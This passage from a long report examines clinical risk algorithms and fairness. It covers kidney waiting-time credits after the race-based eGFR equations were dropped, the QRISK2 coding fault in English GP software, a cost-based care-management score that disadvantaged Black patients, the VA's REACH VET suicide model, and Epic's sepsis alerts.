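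After the deadline, programmes still had to announce the policy to new candidates, check their eligibility and apply for their credits, but the policy did not explicitly require them to tell each new candidate the result. Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, reports that some programmes may not have been telling them. In June 2025 the minority affairs committee asked the board to require a notice saying whether the programme had found evidence and applied for a credit, and a second notice within ten business days of the programme learning the OPTN's decision. It also wanted each programme to write down which records it would search. Several other committees objected to the work involved in sending the notices retrospectively to everyone registered since January 2024. The minority affairs committee kept that requirement but gave programmes a year to comply.

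### Why most Black candidates received no credit

Programmes were slow to start. Howell counts 145 credits in the first two months and 2,320 in June 2023 alone. By the deadline, 13,528 patients had gained waiting time, a median of 1.7 years, and one registration gained 21 years. Another 781 applications remained unprocessed, some because of missing dates or laboratory values and others because the candidate did not qualify.

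The total later rose to 21,119, according to the main study of the policy, which Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. AP reports that fewer than one in three Black candidates received credit, but 21,119 is 37% of the 56,344 Black candidates in the study, so the two shares may rest on different counts. Neither share is limited to *eligible* candidates. Nobody can calculate that share nationally, because the committees decided not to collect the lists it requires.

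Many Black candidates did not qualify for a waiting time correction under the rules. Khazanchi told AP that some people learn they have kidney disease only when their kidneys have failed and they need dialysis urgently. They may have no earlier test in which the multiplier kept their value above 20. Anyone whose first recorded value was 20 or less even with the multiplier also lacks such a test.

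Other people probably had a claim but could not prove it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation and Access to Kidney Transplantation for Black Patients* followed 274 patients whom one centre considered eligible:

| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received credit | 109 |
| Lacked the required laboratory records | 104 |
| Had left the list | 26 |
| Had already received a transplant | 26 |
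| Had died | 9 |

Excluding the 61 people who had died, left the list or received a transplant, about half of the rest went without credit because the centre lacked the right document. These records may be several years old and belong to another health system in another state. Khazanchi suspects that some centres had more staff to search for them than others, and Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* also mentions uneven use of credits across centres. A patient's chance of getting the time back therefore still depended partly on where they were registered, which the compulsory review was meant to prevent.

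### More transplants, then a plateau

Khazanchi and colleagues used OPTN records for 181,314 adults actively waiting for a kidney between January 2022 and June 2025. Their quasi-experimental study compared periods before and after the policy, without random assignment. They used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and estimates how much the rate shifted when the policy began and how its trend changed afterwards.

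The credits totaled 51,061 years of waiting time, again with a median of 1.7 years per person. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0), with increases both for those on dialysis and for those who had not started it. The rate did not change significantly among the other 124,970 candidates.

An earlier analysis, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* by Lyden, Miller and colleagues, gave a similar result. It compared the 14 months before the policy with the 14 months after, adjusting for differences such as diagnosis, insurance and time on dialysis. Transplants from deceased donors became significantly more frequent for Black candidates but not for comparable candidates of other races. Deaths on the waiting list were falling for both groups, with no apparent difference between them after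 the policy began.

Neither analysis can completely isolate the effect of the credits. The ban on race-based equations took effect only five months before the review and also helped Black patients, by letting new candidates start their waiting time earlier. An estimate that puts the whole jump in January 2023 also fits the timing of the credits poorly, since programmes processed hardly any before March.

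After the jump, the rate for Black candidates fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month, a pace that would cancel the gain in 53 months. But the rate for other candidates fell equally fast, so Black candidates kept their gain relative to them. White patients still had the highest transplant rate.

HCPLive reports that new OPTN data show the plateau, but the only study it cites for this is by Khazanchi and colleagues. In the same article, Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, argues that the policy made up for past harm and that the curve flattened once it had done so. A single round of credits could well produce this pattern, because it brings forward transplants for people near the top of the list, but new patients whose doctors never used the multiplier have no lost time to reclaim.

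It is too early to say that the policy has made up for the harm, though. Only 7,484 of the 21,119 credited candidates, or 35%, received a kidney during the study period. The policy also did nothing for people who never joined the list, including any whose referral was delayed by an inflated eGFR until they were too ill. Garimella considers getting onto the list the main remaining barrier. NYU Langone Health's *Most People Seeking a Kidney Transplant Never Reach the Waitlist* (2026) reports that, among 720,348 patients of all races referred for a transplant, 48% never began the evaluation and only 19% completed it.

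### Who moved down the list

Suppose that a few years later Grace has four years of waiting time and Frank has three. His programme finds an old report and credits him with 1.7 more years, so he has 4.7 and moves ahead of her. If a kidney arrives that would suit either of them, Frank gets the offer and Grace keeps waiting.

Grace has lost a place, but she held it only because the formula underestimated how ill Frank was. On this view, the error displaced Frank, and the credit restores the right order without taking anything from Grace that she had a fair claim to.

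The people who lose places today are seldom the people who gained from the error. A patient who received a kidney in 2018 ahead of someone like Frank keeps it. Returning Frank's time instead sets back whoever is now waiting just above him, including people who joined the list after the ban. It can also set back Black patients. The 104 people without records at the single centre lost waiting time to the multiplier, if the centre was right about their eligibility, and then also fell behind candidates who were credited with time.

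The size of the credits raises another question of fairness. The median credit was 1.7 years, more than three times the half-year delay that the study summarised by DocWire News attributed to the multiplier. The two figures describe different groups of patients, but the rules also help to explain the gap. Normally, a patient with an eGFR of 20 or less gains waiting time only from the day they join the list. A credit goes back to the date of the qualifying test, even if the patient joined years later. If Frank and Grace had both reached an eGFR of 19 in 2018 and joined in 2020, only Frank could recover the two years before joining.

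This is fair if the inflated result was what kept Frank's doctor from referring him. If he joined late because he lived far from a transplant centre, and Grace did too, he is compensated for a delay they shared. Old laboratory reports don't show which of these happened. The committees rejected giving everyone the same fixed credit because the time lost varied so much between patients.

HCPLive gives the change for other candidates as 0.6 transplants per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 0.7). The middle of that interval is about −0.6, so the article has probably dropped a minus sign and the best estimate is a small fall. Ebony Boulware, in a commentary published with the study, took the findings to suggest that the policy had not harmed people of other races, but these figures support a more cautious conclusion.

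A simple calculation shows how large a fall to expect. If every extra kidney for a Black candidate had come from someone of another race, the loss would have been spread over a group more than twice as large:

5.3 × 56,344 / 124,970 = 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings.

That is just outside the interval, which is some evidence against a complete one-for-one transfer. But the gain for Black candidates is also uncertain. If it were 3.5, the low end of its interval, the expected loss would be 1.6, which is compatible with the study's results. The likely estimate of −0.6 would mean that about a quarter of the extra transplants would otherwise have gone to other groups. This is only a rough guide because it assumes that the numbers of candidates reflect the numbers of listings.

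Growth in the supply of kidneys can also make a loss harder to detect. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compares the two years before the July 2022 ban with the two years after it, which include most of the first round of credits.

| Kidney transplants | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black recipients | 13,993 (28.4%) | 16,488 (30.2%) | +2,495 |
| White recipients | 20,998 (42.6%) | 21,843 (40.0%) | +845 |
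| All recipients | 49,296 | 54,621 | +5,325 |

White patients received more kidneys than before, but a smaller share of the total. If their share had stayed the same, they would have received about 1,400 more than they did. The policies may not have caused all of this difference, because white patients' share of new registrations fell by a similar amount, from 41.7% to 39.3%.

The finding of no significant change therefore makes a large loss to other groups unlikely. Some people almost certainly still waited longer, because the number of kidneys is limited, but an average over 124,970 candidates cannot identify them. The OPTN did not require programmes to tell candidates that another patient's credit had moved them down the waiting list.

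## The QRISK2 coding fault in English general practice

QRISK2, which English general practitioners (GPs) use to estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke, gave some patients wrong scores for up to seven years because the software in about a third of surgeries supplied it with incorrect medical histories. The QRISK2 formula itself was sound, whereas the errors in the UK liver score and the US kidney equations came from what their designers had put into the formulas.

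The case comes from primary care, not hospitals, and the main treatment at stake was statins. Statins are not scarce, so although the fault misdirected treatment, no patient went without them because another patient received them.

### From the patient's notes to a prescription

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. According to Digital Health's *MHRA issues alert over QRisk2 calculator in TPP* (2016), doctors and academics developed it from GP and socio-economic data. Its inputs include age, body mass index, smoking and other illnesses. Adults aged 40 to 74 should get a QRISK score when they attend an NHS Health Check, so many people with a score feel well.

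Geddes explained how the score affects treatment in *In full*, a letter from NHS England that the GP magazine Pulse printed in June 2016. NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for the health service, recommends that doctors offer statins, which lower cholesterol, to people whose risk exceeds 10% if lifestyle changes don't work or aren't suitable. Until 2014 the threshold was 20%. A risk above 20% was also a reason to offer blood pressure tablets to people with mild hypertension. Some patients, such as those with type 1 diabetes or existing heart disease, already count as high risk, so doctors should not use QRISK2 for them.

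A GP can type a patient's details into the QRISK website, but about 2,600 practices kept their records on SystmOne, TPP's software, which had a built-in QRISK2 calculator. SystmOne searched the patient's notes for the relevant diagnoses and measurements and entered them into the calculator automatically. Practices could also use the scores to search their records for high-risk patients.

### How a diagnosis could go missing

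GP systems store each diagnosis as a code. QRISK2 used a set of codes called Read 2, while SystmOne used another called CTV3, so the built-in calculator needed a table matching the two. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that some codes were missing from the tool before it became part of SystmOne, and that errors in the matching then made the problem worse.

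Harriet, an invented patient of 58, has rheumatoid arthritis, which raises her risk of heart disease. Without it, her ten-year risk would be 8%. Suppose the arthritis multiplies this by 1.5:

correct score = 8% × 1.5 = 12%; score with the arthritis code missing = 8%.

Her GP recorded the arthritis years ago and can see it in the notes. But SystmOne searches for a list of codes that doesn't include hers, so it leaves the arthritis box empty and the calculator returns 8%. That is below the 10% threshold, so her GP has no reason to suggest a statin. A matching error could also raise a patient's score from a true risk of 8% to 12%, if SystmOne treated the code for a harmless condition as arthritis. The public accounts of the fault do not name the diagnoses involved.

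If Harriet's GP had cleared the form and typed in the details herself, she would have got 12%. Geddes confirmed that the fault did not affect scores calculated this way or on the website. The fault was in the inputs, not the formula, so researchers could have tested QRISK2 on a million patients with correct diagnoses and found it accurate. To find the fault, somebody had to run the same patients through both SystmOne and an independent calculator and compare the scores. They also had to check individual patients, because the average gap between the old and recalculated scores was fairly small.

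### Who noticed the fault

NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) states that TPP identified the fault in April 2016 but doesn't explain how. Three months later, one of NHS England's directors told its board that TPP had discovered an error. The details of when and how the error occurred are redacted in the published minutes, NHS England's *Board Meeting Held in Private* (2019).

According to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, GP leaders said that pop-up warnings of possible inaccuracy had already been appearing for some months. Doctors who read them still could not tell which patients had wrong scores, or whether those scores were too high or too low.

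A research group in Leicester had also noticed that SystmOne's calculator differed from the one made by ClinRisk, the company behind QRISK2. LCBRU's *QRisk recalculation discussion* (2015) records that SystmOne had a single tick box for diabetes, while ClinRisk's version separated types 1 and 2. The group asked on a SystmOne user forum which version of the algorithm and which codes the system used. These differences may have been unrelated to the fault, but the notes suggest that outsiders found it hard to check what data SystmOne was using in the formula.

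### Who was told, and when

The dates below come from NHS England, Pulse and Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016). HSCIC was the health service's information centre, and the MHRA regulates medicines and medical devices.

| Date in 2016 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | TPP identifies the errors and reports them to HSCIC |
| 26 April | The MHRA learns of the fault |
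| 29 April | GPs receive an alert and a first list of patients |
| 11 May | The MHRA writes to practices |
| By 12 May | Pulse breaks the story and other news outlets follow |
| 9 June | TPP announces the fix and contacts practices about the patients to review |
| 16 and 29 June | HSCIC alerts practices on other systems to patients who have moved from a SystmOne practice |

GPs therefore learned of the fault within days of the regulator. But the built-in calculator stayed available for about two weeks after 26 April, until the MHRA directed TPP to disable it. Leaving it on is hard to defend, since the website gave correct scores and took only a few minutes' typing to use. The MHRA told Pulse that it would investigate whether the tool should have remained active for so long. In its public statement, last updated on 9 June, MHRA (2016) confirms that the tool is working again and rates the overall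 risk to patients as low, but does not address whether the tool should have been disabled sooner.

Patients were not notified directly at first. The MHRA said that GPs would contact them if action was necessary, so many probably learned of the fault from the news. BBC News' *Statins alert over IT glitch in heart risk tool* reported that thousands of people might have been wrongly given or denied statins, and passed on advice from the Royal College of GPs not to panic. One GP leader feared that patients would stop taking their tablets. In June, NHS England's clinical directors went further than the MHRA, writing that practices needed to tell every patient with a seriously wrong score about the error, how it had happened and what they could do about it.

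### From 20 patients a partner to 270,000

Pulse initially reported that practices were receiving lists of around 20 patients per partner (a GP who co-owns the practice). In June, NHS England estimated that an average practice would have to review up to 100 patients. Across 2,600 practices, that would be up to 260,000 patients, and TPP put the total at 260,000 to 270,000. By 2017, Pulse understood from NHS England that the number was closer to 300,000.

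A practice with five partners would have had 100 patients on its first lists, which looks consistent with the later figures even though the later lists should have been much longer. The first lists covered only scores since October 2015, while the later ones went back to 2009. The most likely explanation is that the way patients were selected changed. By June, TPP and NHS England's clinical experts had agreed which patients most needed a review, and the new lists compared each patient's old score with a current one.

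The 260,000 figure is better understood as the number of records that practices had to check, though press reports often described it as the number of patients affected. Some patients with slightly wrong scores would not have met the criteria for review, and some patients on the lists had never had their treatment changed by the error. TPP expected only a "handful" to need to see a GP again because the error had pushed them across a threshold.

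### The four groups

TPP built new code tables with help from HSCIC and the MHRA, and Pulse reported that the repaired tool had passed an external validation. SystmOne then recalculated the scores and sorted patients into four groups, which NHS England's clinical directors suggested reviewing in this order:

| Priority | Current treatment | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statin | Below 20% | 20% or more, or the patient has a condition that calls for a statin whatever the score |
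| 2 | No statin | Below 10% | 10% to 20% |
| 3 | Statin | 10% or more | Below 10% |
| 4 | Hypertension, but no blood pressure drugs | Below 20% | 20% or more |

The order makes sense given how much treatment each patient could have missed. If a statin cuts the risk of a heart attack or stroke by a quarter, it would lower Harriet's ten-year risk from 12% to 9%. The 10% threshold dates only from 2014, so she could have missed only about two years of treatment because of the fault. If the benefit builds up evenly, those two years would have lowered her risk by 0.6 percentage points, preventing about six heart attacks and strokes among 1,000 people like her. A man with a true risk of 24% but a score of 16% should have been offered a statin even under the old threshold, and could have gone without one since 2009. Seven years of treatment would have lowered his risk by about 4.2 points, preventing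 42 cases per 1,000 such men. The MHRA's description of the risk as low fits Harriet much better than it fits him.

### Would the prescription have been different?

Grant Ingrams, a GP who helped lead the British Medical Association's work on practice IT, told Pulse that doctors would have to judge whether each change was significant and whether they "would have made a different decision at the time". They couldn't tell this from the new scores, because SystmOne had calculated them from the latest information in each record. A woman who scored 9% in 2012 might score 11% in 2016 simply because she was four years older.

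The change of threshold complicates the question further. If Harriet had scored 8% instead of 12% in 2012, the error would have made no difference, because both scores were below the 20% threshold. In 2015, when the threshold was lower, the same error could have meant she was not offered a statin. Even with a correct score, she might have chosen to try losing weight first or refused the tablets.

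Patients already taking statins posed a different problem. Statins lower cholesterol, which QRISK2 takes into account, so a patient's score may drop below 10% because the treatment is working. GPs cannot tell from the new score what it would have been without the statin. Geddes's letter advised them to tell patients this and let them choose whether to stay on the statin or try stopping it. Those who stopped could have their risk checked every year and start again if it rose above 10%.

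### A review without a published result

Desktop checks were supposed to resolve most of the 100 records in each practice, but Ingrams thought many patients would need a conversation, because a GP can hardly tell someone by letter that a computer bug led to their prescription. These conversations take up appointments, so the review may have delayed care for other patients.

According to Pulse's *Half of practices haven’t begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores*, NHS England warned in the summer of 2016 that about half of the SystmOne practices had not yet opened their lists. The Department of Health stopped NHS bodies from negotiating new contracts with TPP.

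In February 2017, NHS England began offering practices £6.50 for each patient on their lists, funded by TPP. For 300,000 patients, the total would have been £1.95 million. Practices that chose to sign up had to check the records, tell patients about any new plan and start any necessary treatment by 31 October 2017, or risk having to repay the money.

They also had to declare how many records they reviewed and how many patients needed a consultation. US kidney programmes only had to attest that they had finished their review, so NHS England was better placed to add up the results, but it does not appear to have published a total. There also seems to be no public estimate of how many people started or stopped a statin after the review, or how many had a heart attack or stroke that a correct score might have helped prevent.

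### Automatic or typed by hand

The fault has made some suppliers wary of building risk calculators into patient records. Ardens, which makes templates for GP systems, cites it as a reason for not producing a built-in version of QRISK3, the more accurate successor to QRISK2. Management in Practice reported in 2023 that NHS England had also confirmed coding "discrepancies" in EMIS, a rival to SystmOne, but considered the risk low and thought that patients would be worse off without the tools, which EMIS kept.

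Typing in all the data by hand would have protected Harriet, but it is slow and introduces other errors. QRISK3 needs 22 pieces of information, and a GP who mistypes a blood pressure can get the wrong score from a working calculator. Most doctors avoid this work. Pulse's *Ongoing QRISK calculator saga impacting patient safety and GP workload, BMA warns* reports that 92% of the scores calculated in 2023/24, about 8 million, still came from QRISK2. In September 2025, NHS England said it was working with suppliers to build in QRISK3, but gave no date.

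## Scores that choose who gets extra follow-up: US care management and veterans' suicide prevention

English GPs got wrong QRISK2 scores because their software fed incorrect patient histories into a sound formula. A score can also misdirect care when its data and arithmetic are right but it predicts something other than what its users need to know. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes one such score, a commercial one that many US health systems were using to choose patients for extra care. It predicted medical costs accurately, but it ranked Black patients below equally sick white patients.

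The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses another score, REACH VET, to decide which patients to contact for suicide prevention. Critics accepted suicide as the right outcome to predict, but objected that the score left out risk factors common among women.

### Who got a place

Care management programmes give patients with complicated illnesses more attention from nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so places are scarce. Obermeyer and colleagues cite industry estimates that scores used to choose patients for this kind of extra care covered about 200 million people in the United States each year.

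The large academic hospital in the study used two cut-offs for the score. It automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for enrolment. For those above the 55th, it sent the patient's primary care doctor some background data and asked whether the patient would benefit.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than white patients with the same score, so the gap did not simply reflect how doctors recorded diagnoses.

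### Cost as a proxy for illness

Isaac, who is Black, and Joan, who is white, are invented patients competing for the last place in a programme. Isaac sees specialists less often than Joan, so his insurer spends less on each of his illnesses.

| | Isaac | Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | 5 | 4 |
| Spending per condition | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| Predicted cost next year | $30,000 | $32,000 |
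| Actual cost next year | $30,000 | $32,000 |

Joan gets the place because her predicted cost is higher, although Isaac is sicker. If the programme prevents one emergency visit a year for every five conditions a patient has, it would prevent one visit a year for Isaac and 0.8 for Joan, so choosing Joan means 0.2 fewer visits prevented a year. Both cost predictions were exactly right, so a more accurate cost model would still have put Joan first.

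The real gap in spending was smaller but followed the same pattern. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, but the researchers point to other obstacles to getting care, including transport, work, child care, discrimination and mistrust of the health system.

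The US kidney equations had multiplied a Black patient's result, so removing race corrected the error. The care management score never used race; it used age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs. A patient like Isaac would score lower simply because his insurer had spent less on him the year before.

### Why the score looked fair

The score passed the obvious test of a cost prediction, which is to compare it with actual costs. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The industry judged accuracy the same way. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used scores, including this one, it measured how well they predicted cost.

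Comparing Black patients' share of the sample with their share of those selected would not have revealed the problem either. They made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, which could have looked like favourable treatment. Their share should have been larger still, because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients.

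To find the fault, the researchers needed the scores, the inputs, the outcome the developers trained the model to predict, and insurance claims linked to diagnoses and laboratory results. With only the scores and costs, they would have concluded that the score was fair. Outsiders seldom get all of this information for a commercial product.

Doctors helped decide who enrolled, so they could have corrected the ranking, but they changed it little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%. Some of the shortfall may be due to administrative rules about who could enrol, and some to doctors seeing only their own patients.

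### Choosing a different outcome

To estimate the effect of the fault, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. No score in actual use could be expected to match that, because the simulation relied on how ill patients turned out to be.

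In a second, more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, again without race, but gave each a different outcome to predict. The table shows the share of each total accounted for by patients above the 97th percentile. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of those selected | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
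|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. Total cost was a poor target for helping the sickest patients and also for saving money, the aim a health system might cite to defend it. Care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and the model trained on total costs identified less avoidable spending than the one trained on avoidable costs. The model trained on illness identified nearly as much as the total-cost model.

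### The manufacturer's response

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which they do not name, only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then trained the model on an index that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include the improvement in a future version. NIHCM, which funded the study, adds in *Research Insights* that the researchers offered other organisations free help in removing bias from their scores.

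The 84% figure comes from a test on data, before any hospital had used the new version to enrol patients. The study's other figures describe one score as it stood a decade ago, so they can't be used to estimate the errors of care management scores in 2026.

Obermeyer and colleagues do not report any notice to patients or any look-back at those the hospital had passed over. A look-back would have been feasible, since the data that revealed the gap also showed which patients fell just below the cut-off and how ill they were. A patient like Isaac had little chance of discovering the problem, because he would have needed to know that the programme existed, that a score controlled entry to it and that the score predicted spending.

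### How the VA chooses whom to contact

REACH VET began in 2017. According to Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), the VA started with 381 variables from health records, including diagnoses, prescriptions, emergency visits and previous suicide attempts. Ronald Kessler, a Harvard researcher, reduced them to 61 using lasso regression, which drops variables that add little to the prediction.

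Each month, the VA scores everyone who has used its health care in the past two years and flags the top 0.1% at each of 141 facilities, according to *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021). *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* reports that the score estimates the risk of suicide over the next 30 days and flagged about 6,800 people a month in 2021. Because patients are ranked within their own facility, a score high enough to be flagged at one may be too low at another.

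A coordinator at the facility sees the names on a dashboard and alerts each veteran's clinician, who reviews the veteran's care and gets in touch. The clinician and veteran may agree on a safety plan for what the veteran can do in a crisis. Matthew Miller, who directs the VA's suicide prevention work, told Government Executive that the conversations are unscripted, but that a clinician would typically tell the veteran they had been identified as at elevated risk and offer help. In his example, the clinician does not mention an algorithm. Flagged veterans who are reached still learn more than the care management patients apparently did. Staff reached 32% of flagged veterans in March 2017. By December 2018 they were trying to contact 86% and reaching 61%.

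### Fewer recorded attempts, but no clear fall in deaths

The model flags veterans at a particularly bad time, and many would improve without any help, so the VA could not judge the programme simply by comparing them before and after contact. McCarthy and colleagues therefore also looked at veterans just below the cut-off, in the top 0.3% but not the top 0.1%. They also applied the model to 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, to identify the veterans it would have placed in each group. For each group, they compared the share with a recorded suicide attempt in the six months before and after selection.

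| Change in share with a recorded attempt | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| With the programme | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

Suicide attempts fell by 10 percentage points among flagged veterans, but based on the comparisons, the programme might explain only 2 points of that fall. Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to 5 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 6). Because such a simple adjustment changed the estimate so much, the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The estimate could also be too low, because staff who pay closer attention to a veteran are likely to record more attempts.

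The evaluation also found more completed appointments, more new safety plans and fewer psychiatric admissions, but no effect on deaths by suicide. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years and again found none. At 24 months, the estimated risk was 8% lower with the programme, with a confidence interval from 32% lower to 24% higher. They calculated that detecting a 10% reduction over a year would take about 1.4 million patients. David Shulkin, who launched the programme and later ran the VA, told Government Executive that research had shown it was saving lives. The two evaluations don't support that claim, although they can't rule out a useful benefit.

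The programme could not prevent most suicides among VA patients, because it contacts so few of them. In the VA's early research, the top 0.1% died by suicide at 30 times the average rate, which would make them about 3% of all suicides (30 × 0.1%). *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction model*, a study from October 2025, found that the model missed 98.1% of suicides and that one in every 2,000 veterans it flagged died by suicide (a PPV of 0.05%). Kessler told Government Executive that another model, applied to veterans who had recently been in hospital, would identify three times as many of the veterans who die by suicide for the same money and effort. That research was still under way, but if he is right, the VA's choice of whom to score leaves more people out of the programme than any single variable in the model does.

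### Risks common among women

In 2024, the advocacy group Disabled American Veterans and then the Fuller Project, a non-profit newsroom, criticised the model's variables. The Fuller Project's investigation, published by The Markup as *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), reported that the model raised the scores of veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but did not do so for any comparable group of women. The model also left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, both linked to suicide among women veterans. In VA screening, about one in three women and one in 50 men report sexual trauma during their service.

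Miller replied that the VA had considered sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables and found it was not among the strongest predictors. Being a man, especially a white man, predicted suicide better, and divorce or bereavement predicted it only in men. In Nextgov/FCW's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024), another VA official said the model prioritised people at the highest risk rather than men, but confirmed that being male raised the score.

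The VA has a good case for including sex in its risk model. In 2023, according to the VA, the suicide rate was 37.8 per 100,000 among male veterans and 13.9 per 100,000 among female veterans. A model without sex as a factor would probably overestimate women's risk and underestimate men's.

Leaving out sexual trauma is harder to defend. Kate and Liam are invented veterans competing for one outreach place. Among women with the same records as Kate, a third have experienced sexual trauma and have a monthly suicide risk of 6 in 10,000, while the others have a risk of 3 in 10,000. A model that doesn't know who has experienced it gives them all the average:

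(6 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 4 in 10,000.

Kate is in the higher-risk third, but she scores 4. Liam correctly scores 5 and gets the place. The model is perfectly calibrated for women as a group, yet it ranks Kate below Liam, although her risk is higher. In practice the error may be smaller, because a diagnosis of depression or a prescription can provide some of the same information.

Miller's answer may be true without resolving this problem. Most VA patients are men, and men account for an even larger majority of suicides, so a method that keeps the variables most useful across all patients will tend to keep those that work best for men. Naomi Mathis of Disabled American Veterans also pointed out that many people never report sexual trauma, which makes it look less important in the records than it is. Leaving it out affects men too. If the screening rates hold for all of the VA's roughly 9 million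 patients, about 800,000 of whom are women, then roughly 267,000 women and 164,000 men would screen positive for sexual trauma.

Women made up 7% of flagged veterans in the 2021 evaluation. At the 2023 suicide rates for all veterans, they would account for only about 3.5% of suicides among the VA's patients, so women do not seem to have been short of places overall. This does not settle the argument, because those places may have gone to the wrong women.

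The two sides also seem to use different standards of fairness. The VA told Nextgov/FCW that it tests whether the model estimates risk fairly in different groups, which sounds like a calibration check. Its critics want the model to find at-risk women as reliably as at-risk men. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) explain in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that when an outcome is more common in one group, an imperfect score generally cannot be calibrated for both groups and also have equal error rates in both.

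### The revised model

The VA released REACH VET 2.0 in 2025. According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), it added variables for military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence and removed those for race and ethnicity. The department had also considered pregnancy, endometriosis and other conditions that affect women. Evan Carey, an AI official at the VA, told Congress that the update was meant to keep the model good at finding veterans at the highest risk. Smith (2026) reports in *VA Lists Suicide Prevention, EHR Applications in AI Inventory* that the programme was still in use at the start of 2026.

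Both published evaluations studied veterans selected before the revision, so the results can't show whether the revision helped women. Each woman it moves into the top 0.1% also displaces someone, as Kate would rightly displace Liam. Removing race is a less certain improvement. If white veterans are at higher risk than others with the same records, as Miller said the data showed, the new model may underestimate their risk unless its other variables compensate.

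### A wrong target and missing predictors

Better data would eventually help Kate, since a model that predicted suicide perfectly would rank her above Liam. Isaac's score predicted cost, so even perfect data would not help him. His hospital had to choose a different outcome for the score to predict, which it could do with records it already had.

The two errors also need different tests. Hospitals' routine subgroup checks, which would have compared the accuracy of cost predictions for Black and white patients, would have found nothing wrong. The fault appeared only when the researchers compared scores with illness. For REACH VET, the VA has to check how well the score ranks women against other women, and it has few deaths to work with. Dent and colleagues counted 566 suicides within six months among 266,246 observations, and 7.7% of the observations were of women. If women had died at the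 same rate as men, about 44 of the suicides would have been among women.

REACH VET may also have a problem with its target. It ranks veterans by their risk of dying by suicide, but non-fatal attempts are the only suicidal behaviour it has been shown to reduce. Dent and colleagues suggest that outreach may work less well for men and for people who use more lethal methods. If so, the veterans at highest risk are not always those who would gain most from a call.

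## The Epic sepsis models and the attention of ward staff

Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic patient records, builds its sepsis models into software that serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to a company figure in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The models score hospital patients every 15 minutes, and each alert immediately takes a nurse or doctor away from other work. Clinicians using REACH VET have time to work through its list of veterans because they get a new one only once a month.

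When researchers in Michigan tested version 1 of the Epic sepsis model in 2021, it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Version 2, released in 2022, is much better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without, but most of its alerts are still false.

### Why the alerts interrupt people

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It affects 1.7 million US adults a year, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Doctors can easily miss it early on because its first signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, have many other causes.

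The main treatments for sepsis are antibiotics and fluids, which work best when given early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. If that is a relative increase, a patient with a 10% chance of dying would have a 10.4% chance after one hour's delay and about 12% after five.

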